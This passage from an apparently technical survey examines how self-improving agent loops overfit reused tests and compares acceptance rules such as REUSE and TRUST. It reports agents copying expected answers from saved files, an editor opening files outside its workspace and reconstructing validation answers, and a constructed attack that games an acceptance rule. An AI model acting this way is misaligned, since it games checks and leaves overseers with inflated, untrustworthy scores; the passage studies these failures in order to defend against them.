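Commercial users often have even fewer cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrites prompts for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. A coordinating agent evaluates the starting prompt once, then splits the cases into training and held-out sets with the same mix of passes and failures. The split stays fixed for the whole run. The models that diagnose failures and write edits see only training cases. After each round, the coordinator extracts only the held-out pass rate, not which cases failed or why.

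The loop keeps an edit only if the training pass rate doesn't fall. It raises a warning if the training rate goes up while the held-out rate doesn't. The held-out cases are meant to catch overfitting, not to choose prompts, but they become selection data if someone drops a prompt because of a warning.

The largest set had 100 cases, 81 for training and 19 held out. One run on it raised the training pass rate by 11.1 percentage points and the held-out rate by 10.5. Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence and treats this as the only result that supports a claim about generalization. The evidence is still thin, because the gains amount to nine training cases and two held-out cases, and repeating an unchanged evaluation typically moved the result by up to one case.

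Elsewhere the holdout had only four to eight cases, and Wahi calls it "a smoke alarm rather than a measurement". Even that may be generous, because if an edit lowered the true pass rate from 80% to 60%, six held-out cases would show no drop about a third of the time, assuming the results are independent. Hiding the details of these cases keeps the editor from fitting to them but doesn't make so small a sample more informative. Most sets have fewer than 20 cases, and for these the loop skips the holdout altogether.

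Wahi's early runs also show why a loop needs to enforce such restrictions. The solvers had access to files, including saved results from earlier evaluations, and some copied the expected answers. On one set they passed all 47 cases, but with the same instructions and no files or tools, they passed 68.1%.

### Pass/fail results without the questions

In VHarness-SRSI, Lin and colleagues redesigned their video loop to give the editor feedback without content. The editor gets each harness's validation score, along with the same outcomes and usage counts as in the most restricted of the three conditions described earlier, listed under opaque question identifiers. Only the harness has access to the question and the video, and only while it runs.

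Access rules on all of the editor's file, search and command-line tools keep it away from the datasets, stored outputs and held-out results. In the earlier loop, Lin and colleagues had to exclude two runs because the editor had opened files outside its workspace.

In one run, the editor still worked out the answers to 402 of 450 validation questions by combining the solver's correct answers across many harnesses. The automatic check described earlier kept it from building those answers into a harness. Without that check, hiding the text would have offered much less protection.

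The redesign also changes the search, because hiding content from the editor doesn't make comparisons less noisy. An edit to one type of mechanism changed the correctness of 48 of the 450 answers on average when the editor could change every part of the harness, and 20 when it could change only how the harness retrieves frames. Changing more answers makes a comparison noisier, and a larger search also tests each combination of mechanisms less often. Lin and colleagues estimate that the full search had a 14% chance of detecting a real gain of 1 point, compared with 45% for the search limited to retrieval.

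The new search has three stages:

1. *Warm-up.* Each round tests five harnesses. The editor designs three freely, removes one type of mechanism from the champion for the fourth, and roughly doubles or halves the use of a mechanism for the fifth. The loop runs these controlled trials regardless of earlier results, so one unlucky result can't rule out an idea. After eight to ten rounds, the best harness becomes the common starting point.
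2. *Separate branches.* Up to seven branches each develop one kind of change, such as the number of frames or the use of several roles that debate the answer. Each branch tests three harnesses, about half of the branches continue to 15, and at most three move on.
3. *Combination.* The editor reduces each surviving branch to a small edit. With three edits, the loop tests all seven combinations, so the estimated effect of each edit averages over four comparisons. It then tests 30 further refinements and returns the harness with the best validation score.

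A run tests at most about 156 harnesses, compared with 150 in the original loop, but uses more evaluations for each decision. In the branches, each decision on the Video-MME benchmark used an average of 9.8 evaluations instead of 1.55, which raised the estimated chance of detecting a 1-point gain from 13% to 50%.

The table compares the two loops' scores, averaged over three runs each. The scores are accuracies in percent, except on MomentSeeker, where they measure the overlap between the predicted and correct time spans.

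| Benchmark | Original, validation | Original, held-out | Redesigned, validation | Redesigned, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 72.2 | 66.5 | 75.0 | 70.1 |
| LongVideoBench | 70.2 | 66.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| OVO-Bench | 72.9 | 67.2 | 73.8 | 72.5 |
| MomentSeeker | 23.8 | 19.0 | 25.3 | 23.0 |

The average held-out score rose from 54.8 to 58.2, a relative gain of 6.2%. The average gap between validation and held-out scores fell by 37.9%, from 4.95 to 3.08 points.

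The second figure depends heavily on OVO-Bench, where the gap fell from 5.7 points to 1.3. Without that benchmark, the average gap would have fallen by about 22%. On LongVideoBench, the gap grew slightly. The redesigned harnesses also used more computation on most benchmarks, for example 106 frames per Video-MME question instead of 55. When Lin and colleagues limited them to the number of frames the original loop used, the average gain in held-out score fell from 3.4 points to 1.7.

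### How much came from hiding the questions

One ablation adds the restrictions in two steps. It uses LongVideoBench runs from the three-condition experiment described earlier.

| Loop | Validation | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Editor sees questions and videos | 71.0% | 65.4% |
| Same loop, content hidden | 71.2% | 66.9% |
| Full redesign | 71.1% | 67.3% |

Hiding the content accounted for about 80% of the improvement in held-out accuracy, but the total improvement was only 1.9 points, with three runs per loop. The original loop also reached 66.6% on this benchmark in the main comparison, only 0.3 points below the version with hidden content, though it ran for 50 rounds there instead of 30 and had additional tools.

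On Video-MME, where the redesign gained 3.6 points, hiding content seems to have mattered less. Lin and colleagues tested a variant that hid the content and kept the later stages but replaced the controlled trials in the warm-up with free proposals. It scored 73.8% on validation and 67.3% on held-out questions, only 0.8 points above the original loop. The gap between its two scores was 6.5 points, wider than the original's 5.7, even though the editor never saw a question.

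Most of the gain on Video-MME therefore seems to depend on the controlled trials. All three runs with them beat all three without them on held-out questions. The harnesses from the runs with trials also used more frames per question, 106 against 77. Adjusting for this leaves an advantage of about 2 points, though an adjustment based on six runs can't be precise.

### Summaries that leave out the tasks

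A summary can contribute to overfitting without including any task text. In another Video-MME ablation, a researcher used the warm-up report, which contains only statistics about each mechanism, to define the branches. The resulting harnesses had higher validation accuracy than those from the fixed branches (75.9% against 75.0%) but lower held-out accuracy (68.2% against 70.1%). Lin and colleagues conclude that the researcher's branches had overfitted to the validation evidence. There were again only three runs per version, so chance could explain the result, but overfitting is plausible because the statistics came from the same questions that were later used to select the winner.

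Summaries also need some care in what they include. An error message from the harness's own code helps the editor fix a crash and usually reveals little about the task, but a message from a failed test may contain the expected answer.

As with Meta-Harness, checks for copied text catch only some overfitting. In Wahi's loop, a model reviews each edit and rejects it if it repeats about ten or more consecutive words from a training case. But this check can miss a limit on contract length that the editor inferred from three failing cases. A sound rule taken from a published standard could have the same wording, so a reviewer who sees only the rule can't tell whether it is overfitted.

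### What a restricted editor can miss

In the invoice example, an editor given only a pass/fail result learns that the task failed, but not that the program writes dates day first or that the solver never ran the tests. If usage counts showed that the solver had run no tests on this or most other failed tasks, the editor could add a general instruction to run them. It still would not learn the day-first rule, which is the purpose of the restriction. But somebody has to decide in advance which operations to count, and if they leave out test runs, the restriction prevents the useful repair as well as the harmful one.

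In the video experiments, hiding the content did not visibly hurt the results. Many of the useful changes, such as showing the solver more frames, apply to every question and appear directly in the counts. Coding failures are more varied. A missing library, a wrong date format and a command that timed out can all look like the same failed task. An editor without traces can still guess the cause and try a repair, but each guess takes an evaluation to test.

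In Lumer and colleagues' experiment with cited reports, a breakdown of errors helped but a single overall score didn't, which suggests that losing this detail can matter.

In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case of no measurements. Agents had to complete a table of how well 16 ways of processing a dataset worked. They started with two known values, could request eight more and had to predict the other six. When their requests got real replies, agents matched an earlier successful run in 9 of 30 attempts on one dataset and 16 of 30 on another. None of the 30 attempts on either dataset succeeded when the replies were empty.

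Part of this difference was automatic, because the evaluator inserted the measured values directly into the table it scored. For the first dataset, Ning and colleagues' conservative 99% interval also includes zero. The experiment suggests that reasoning alone is a poor substitute for facts about a particular dataset, but it provides little evidence about how detailed the feedback has to be.

### Full traces on some tasks, scores on others

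A compromise is to give the editor full traces from the diagnostic tasks and only minimal feedback on separate selection tasks. If the invoice task is diagnostic, the editor can read its trace and write either the instruction to run the tests or the day-first rule. The instruction should help on 60 selection tasks from other programs and the rule shouldn't, so the selection score tends to favor the instruction, which is the more general repair. The editor can't adjust the harness to individual selection tasks because it doesn't learn which tasks' results changed.

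VERSE works roughly this way but returns a fairly detailed summary. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' ladder experiment worked under a stricter version, with full access to the training data but only one bit of feedback per submission from the validation data. Their success therefore supports this compromise more than it supports hiding everything from the editor.

The arrangement doesn't remove selection bias or protect against benchmark-wide shortcuts such as LiveMath's always-correct option.

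The main drawback is that the benchmark has to supply more tasks. If 40 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks were used for diagnosis and the other 49 for selection, none would be left for reporting. Developers can stretch a small set a little by moving tasks from selection to diagnosis during a run, for example when the editor has run out of new failures to read. But each move leaves fewer tasks for deciding which changes to keep, and developers can't move a task back once the editor has read its traces.

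## Rules for accepting a change when the tests are reused

Hiding the selection tasks from the editor limits what it can fit, but the loop still needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. The simplest is to keep a change whenever the new version scores higher. *VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule while alternating between training a model's weights and editing its harness. After each round of training, the model attempts the same 53 or 58 validation tasks (depending on the benchmark) with the old and new harnesses, and VACE keeps the new one only if it scores higher. VACE accepted 25 of 44 edits and rejected 17 that scored lower and 2 that tied.

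Checking edits this way seems better than accepting all of them. Test accuracy on OfficeQA was 45.3% with the rule and 40.7% without it. On AutomationBench, a set of business workflows, the scores were 75.2% and 68.2%. But each figure comes from a single trained agent, and the difference on OfficeQA is five of 109 questions.

The rule offers little protection against inflated scores. The best validation score on OfficeQA was 60.4%, about 15 points above the selected agent's test score, although the starting agent scored about the same on both sets (30.3% and 32.1%). Some of this gap comes from choosing among training checkpoints as well as harnesses. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their rule relies on noisy scores and that reusing the validation set can bias those scores.

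### How useless changes get accepted

In the opening example, the loop replaced a solver that passed 12 of 60 tasks with one that passed 15. Suppose the two versions had different results on 13 tasks, and the new version won 8 of these and lost 5. If the change made no real difference, the new version would still win at least 8 of the 13 about 29% of the time. VACE's rule requires only 7 wins out of the 13, so it would accept such a useless change half of the time.

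Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, identify three sources of false acceptances, meaning changes that a loop accepts although they don't raise accuracy on new tasks:

- *Selection within a round.* If the loop tests eight candidates and takes the best, it favors the luckiest.
- *Repeated testing.* If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 such changes passes is 92%.
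- *Adaptive dependence.* An editor that learns which changes the loop accepted can propose more of the kind that happened to suit these tasks.

Standard statistical corrections account for selection and repetition by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. They don't cover adaptive dependence, because they assume nobody used the test data to choose what to test.

### REUSE's test and error budget

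Sun and colleagues' acceptance rule, REUSE, covers all three. It compares each candidate with the current agent on a fixed set of evaluation tasks and looks only at the tasks where their results differ. If there are M such tasks and the candidate wins n₊ of them, REUSE calculates

P(at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin)

This is the *paired sign test*. A small probability is evidence of a real improvement. The probability is 0.29 for 8 wins out of 13, 0.046 for 10 and 0.0017 for 12.

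The editor sees only which candidate REUSE accepted, if any, without scores or a list of tasks. The one-bit ladder restricts feedback in a similar way, but it accepts any new best score, while REUSE also requires the lead to be larger than chance would explain.

Limiting the feedback isn't enough, because the decisions also reveal something about the tasks. REUSE, like the counting bound, accounts for this by correcting for every comparison the loop could have made, including those on paths it never took.

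With K candidates per round, the number of possible histories at round t after p acceptances is C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ, and each leads to K comparisons. REUSE gives every one of these comparisons the error budget

δ = α × w × v / [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where α is the budget for the whole run, w = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)]. In round 3 with two candidates per round and one earlier acceptance, there are four possible histories and eight possible comparisons, so each gets 1/576 of α. Summed over all rounds and histories, the budgets come to no more than α, because the weights w and v each add up to 1.

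REUSE normally spends half of δ on the sign test and half on a lower bound for the size of the gain. If several candidates pass, it accepts the one with the largest measured gain. Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every change accepted during the run is a true improvement on the population of tasks. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. The evaluation tasks are independent draws from that population, and they had no influence on the starting agent, the development data or the editor's random choices.
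2. During the search, the evaluation tasks influence the candidates only through the acceptance decisions.

Related tasks and pretraining contamination can easily break these assumptions, as with the counting bound. VERSE's list of fixed and broken tasks would also violate the second assumption, and so would a developer who adjusts the editor's prompt after looking at the scores.

### How large a gain REUSE can detect

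Sun and colleagues give a formula for the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect:

√[2d ln(2/δ) / n]

Here n is the number of evaluation tasks and d is the share on which the two agents get different results. A realistic value for d is about 22%, because a typical SWE-bench edit in DGM changed the result of about 13 of 58 tasks. The table applies the formula with a total error budget of 5%.

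| Evaluation tasks | Tasks that differ | Candidates per round | Round | Earlier acceptances | δ | Detectable gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 22% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0125 | 19.3 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 8 | 50 | 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.8 |

Sun and colleagues prove the formula only in the limit of many tasks, so its result for 60 tasks is an approximation. The exact sign test gives nearly the same answer. In round 1, it has to give a probability of 0.00625 or less. With 13 differing tasks, that takes 12 wins and 1 loss, a lead of 11 tasks or 18 points.

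Few edits gain 19 points, which by He's estimates would be almost three standard deviations above the average effect of DGM's edits. REUSE would reject nearly everything DGM produced, including most of the useful edits. Detecting a gain of 5 points in round 1 would take about 900 tasks.

With 60 tasks, the budget also runs out quickly. A candidate that wins all 13 differing tasks gets a probability of 1/8,192. REUSE's threshold falls below this value in round 10 if it hasn't accepted any changes, or in round 4 if it has accepted one. After that, no edit with 13 differing tasks can pass, even if it wins them all.

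With 10,000 tasks, REUSE can go on much longer. The budget for one comparison shrinks by a factor of about 100 billion between the last two rows of the table, but the detectable gain only roughly doubles, because the formula uses the logarithm of the budget.

Some increase is unavoidable if the rule has to withstand every possible editor. Sun and colleagues prove this for a class of threshold rules by constructing an attack. The editor makes a series of small changes containing random variations and learns from the rule's decisions which variations happen to suit the evaluation tasks. It then combines those variations into a single change that passes but has no real benefit. The attack uses graded scores, so the proof doesn't cover every rule for pass/fail tasks.

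As with the leaderboard attack, an ordinary editor is unlikely to behave like this, so REUSE's correction is probably stricter than most loops need.

### An experiment with thousands of examples

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on the Covertype dataset, using a classifier that predicts a plot of land's forest type from 54 features such as elevation and soil. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the classifier's settings. They repeated the search with 30 random seeds, using either 2,000 or 10,000 reused examples. They counted an acceptance as false if the change did not raise accuracy on 50,000 untouched examples.

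The table compares REUSE with four of the seven other rules. Final gains are in percentage points over the starting classifier.

| Rule | False acceptances, 2,000 examples | Final gain | False acceptances, 10,000 examples | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best of eight if it scores higher | 75 of 390 (19.2%) | 7.04 | 71 of 426 (16.7%) | 7.19 |
| The same, but edit one of the top four versions | 89 of 429 (20.7%) | 6.72 | 59 of 410 (14.4%) | 6.85 |
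| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 4 of 193 (2.1%) | 6.45 | 3 of 243 (1.2%) | 7.23 |
| Split the 5% evenly over 1,600 tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false acceptances and finished within 0.04 points of the best rule at both sizes. But the simplest rule, accepting any higher score, led to classifiers that were just as good, so its false acceptances did little lasting damage. The clearest benefit of REUSE was a more accurate record. With 2,000 examples, the reused set overstated the final gain by 0.05 points under REUSE and by 0.43 under the simplest rule.

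The results also don't show that correcting for adaptive dependence was necessary. The rule that split its budget evenly had no false acceptances either, even though it makes no such correction and its editor received exact scores.

REUSE's large final gain is probably due in large part to infrequent testing. Its editor improved a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it only when it looked clearly better there. In a follow-up with 2,000 reused examples, this led to about four tests per run, so several small improvements could pass together as one large one. When Sun and colleagues tested a candidate in every round, REUSE accepted fewer changes than the rule with the even split. Over 30 runs, it accepted only 30 changes with 2,000 examples and 100 with 10,000.

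Holding back changes until they add up to a large gain could also help an agent loop with plenty of diagnostic tasks. But the experiment gives little evidence about whether REUSE would work for coding agents, a question Sun and colleagues leave to future work. The editor adjusted eleven settings instead of rewriting code, each classifier gave the same predictions every time, and a random split made the examples independent. Each evaluation was also cheap enough to use thousands of examples, whereas DGM's test on 60 tasks cost hundreds of dollars.

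### Allowing some bad changes

A few bad changes may be tolerable if the loop makes more progress overall. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* proposes TRUST, a rule that limits the expected share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. In the main experiments, the limit was 30%, and a loss of 10 points or more was unacceptable.

TRUST gathers evidence through a series of bets, much like the test on DGM's logs. It starts each comparison with a capital of 1 and draws validation questions one at a time. The capital tends to shrink if the new version loses 10 points or more, so a large capital is evidence against such a loss. TRUST accepts the change as soon as the capital reaches a threshold. If it spreads its 30% budget evenly over 30 rounds, the threshold is 100 in the first round. In the second round, it is 50 if the first change passed and 100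 if it didn't.

In TRUST, accepting a change lowers the threshold for the next one, because one bad change makes up a smaller share of a longer list of accepted changes. REUSE becomes stricter after an acceptance, because a single mistake anywhere in the run would break its guarantee. TRUST also lets a language model spend more of the budget on changes it considers promising, and TRUST's guarantee holds even if the model judges them badly.

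TRUST has the user assume an allowance for how much reusing questions inflates each comparison, and its guarantee holds only if that allowance is large enough. The main experiments used an allowance equivalent to 2 points, and the paper gives no method for estimating the right value. In the paper's 20-question stress test, where edits could store answers, the reused questions overstated the total gain by more than 20 points, so 2 points per comparison could be far too small for some loops.

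The experiments covered two models and three benchmarks: HotpotQA, DROP (questions about numbers in a text) and APPS (programming problems). Each benchmark had 200 validation and 300 test examples, with 30 rounds and five runs per combination. Under the rule that accepts any higher score, 45.6% of the accepted changes brought no improvement, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. If the 45.6% comes from the 300 test examples, some of it is probably noise, because 300 examples are too few to distinguish a tiny gain from a tiny loss.

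Final performance differed much less. Averaged over the six combinations, scores rose by 24.8 points with TRUST and by 23.6 points with the rule that accepts any higher score, which did better than TRUST in two of the six. Scores rose by 22.4 points with PACE, which limits the chance of a false acceptance in each round separately, and only 1.1% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement. This result and the 5% test on Covertype suggest that an ordinary test of each change removes most false acceptances, even without a guarantee for the whole run.

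SGM, an earlier rule, limits the chance of any false acceptance during the run. One version of it rejected every change, and another accepted only three across all its runs. The comparison didn't include REUSE, which has an equally strict guarantee. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), SGM's guarantee covers improvement on the reused pool of tasks, while REUSE's covers improvement on the population the pool was drawn from.

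### Checking failures and successes separately

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, start from a different worry, that a change can fix failures and damage tasks that used to work. Let Z be the current agent's failure rate, L the points that a change adds through previously failed tasks, and D the average change, up or down, on tasks that previously succeeded. The overall gain is then at least

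L − (1 − Z)D

If an agent solves 20% of its tasks and its scores on those tasks change by an average of 25 points, those changes lower its overall score by at most 5 points (0.2 × 25). If the repaired failures add 8 points to the overall score, the net gain is at least 3 points.

The Two-Gate rule accepts a change if the estimate of L is high enough, the estimate of D is low enough, and the guaranteed gain stays positive after subtracting the estimation errors. For each accepted change, the user sets the probability that it falls short of its guaranteed gain. If these probabilities add up to 5% over a run, the final agent's total improvement is, with 95% confidence, at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. Cai and colleagues assume that the validation tasks represent the users' tasks and that the mix of those tasks doesn't change as the agent changes. They also require new reference data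 after each acceptance, so the rule isn't designed for a loop that keeps using one fixed set.

Two-Gate has trouble accepting improvements to an agent that is already good, because it counts the largest allowed change on successful tasks as a loss. If that limit is 10 points, an agent that solves 90% of its tasks must gain 9 of the remaining 10 points to offset the assumed loss. A second rule, Measured-margin, instead subtracts the loss measured on the validation data for each change. It can accept improvements that Two-Gate can't, but smaller gains still take more evaluation to confirm.

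In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, a related rule may have rejected many useful changes. An agent produced 288 edits to a harness for DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, and the rule accepted only two, based on 48 validation tasks per edit. On separate tasks, with three new runs of each agent, between 26% and 39% of the edits appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had produced them.

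However, most of these edits may not have been improvements. The target required a gain of 5 points from repaired failures but allowed scores on successful tasks to change by an average of 50 points, which guarantees an overall gain only if the agent fails more than 90% of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for one edit that was rejected. In validation, its estimated gain from repaired failures was 14.6 points, but the lower confidence limit was 3.8, below the required 5. The additional runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks.

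The table compares the four rules, with the guarantees at the settings described above.

| Rule | Guarantee | Treatment of reused tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VACE | None | No correction | Accepted 25 of 44 edits; higher test scores than without a rule |
| REUSE | 95% chance that every accepted change is an improvement | Reveals only decisions and corrects for every possible history | 0 of 274 acceptances were false |
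| TRUST | On average, at most 30% of accepted changes lose 10 points or more | Assumes a limit on the inflation | 2.8% of accepted changes brought no improvement |
| Two-Gate and related rules | A limit set by the user on the chance that a change falls short of its guaranteed gain | Require new reference data after each acceptance | Approved 2 of 288 edits |

### Fresh tasks and repeated runs

Using fresh tasks for every decision would remove adaptive dependence, because no earlier result on those tasks could have influenced the candidates. But splitting a fixed supply leaves few tasks for each decision. If a loop divided 10,000 tasks into 50 sets of 200, tested eight candidates on each set and split the 5% budget evenly over the 400 tests, the smallest detectable gain would be about 7 points by the formula above. REUSE can detect a gain of 1.8 points even in round 50, because it uses all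 10,000 tasks in each round and its correction grows only with the logarithm of the number of histories.

A steady supply of new tasks, such as SWE-rebench's monthly issues, makes fresh tests more practical. A loop could use one test set for several rounds and then replace it. Sun and colleagues suggest extending REUSE to test sets refreshed this way, but their current theorem doesn't cover them.

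Running the same tasks again reduces noise but not fit to the validation tasks. In the DGM run without an archive, the change in score from parent to child had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If the edits had no effect, as He assumes when estimating the noise, all of that spread came from variation between attempts. Averaging three attempts by each agent would then reduce the standard deviation to about 1.9 points.

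Developers also have to plan repeated runs in advance. If a loop reruns only the candidates that narrowly failed and accepts them when they pass, useless changes get a second chance to be accepted. REUSE's sign test requires a single pass or fail for each task, so Sun and colleagues provide a separate version, based on a confidence bound, for averages over several attempts.

Developers often need to show only that the final agent is better than the one they started with, not that every step was an improvement. A single planned comparison on 60 fresh tasks can show this with less evidence than REUSE requires. If the two agents' results differ on 13 tasks, the final agent passes at the usual 5% level with 10 wins and 3 losses, while REUSE needs 12 wins and 1 loss in its first round. The gains from successive edits can also add up, so the final agent's lead may be much larger than the gain from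 any single edit, and therefore easier to detect.

The same effect appears in the Covertype experiment. With 2,000 examples, REUSE's classifiers improved by 7.0 points on average. Adding up the lower bounds for each accepted change guaranteed an improvement of 0.9 points, while comparing the final classifier directly with the first guaranteed 3.1.
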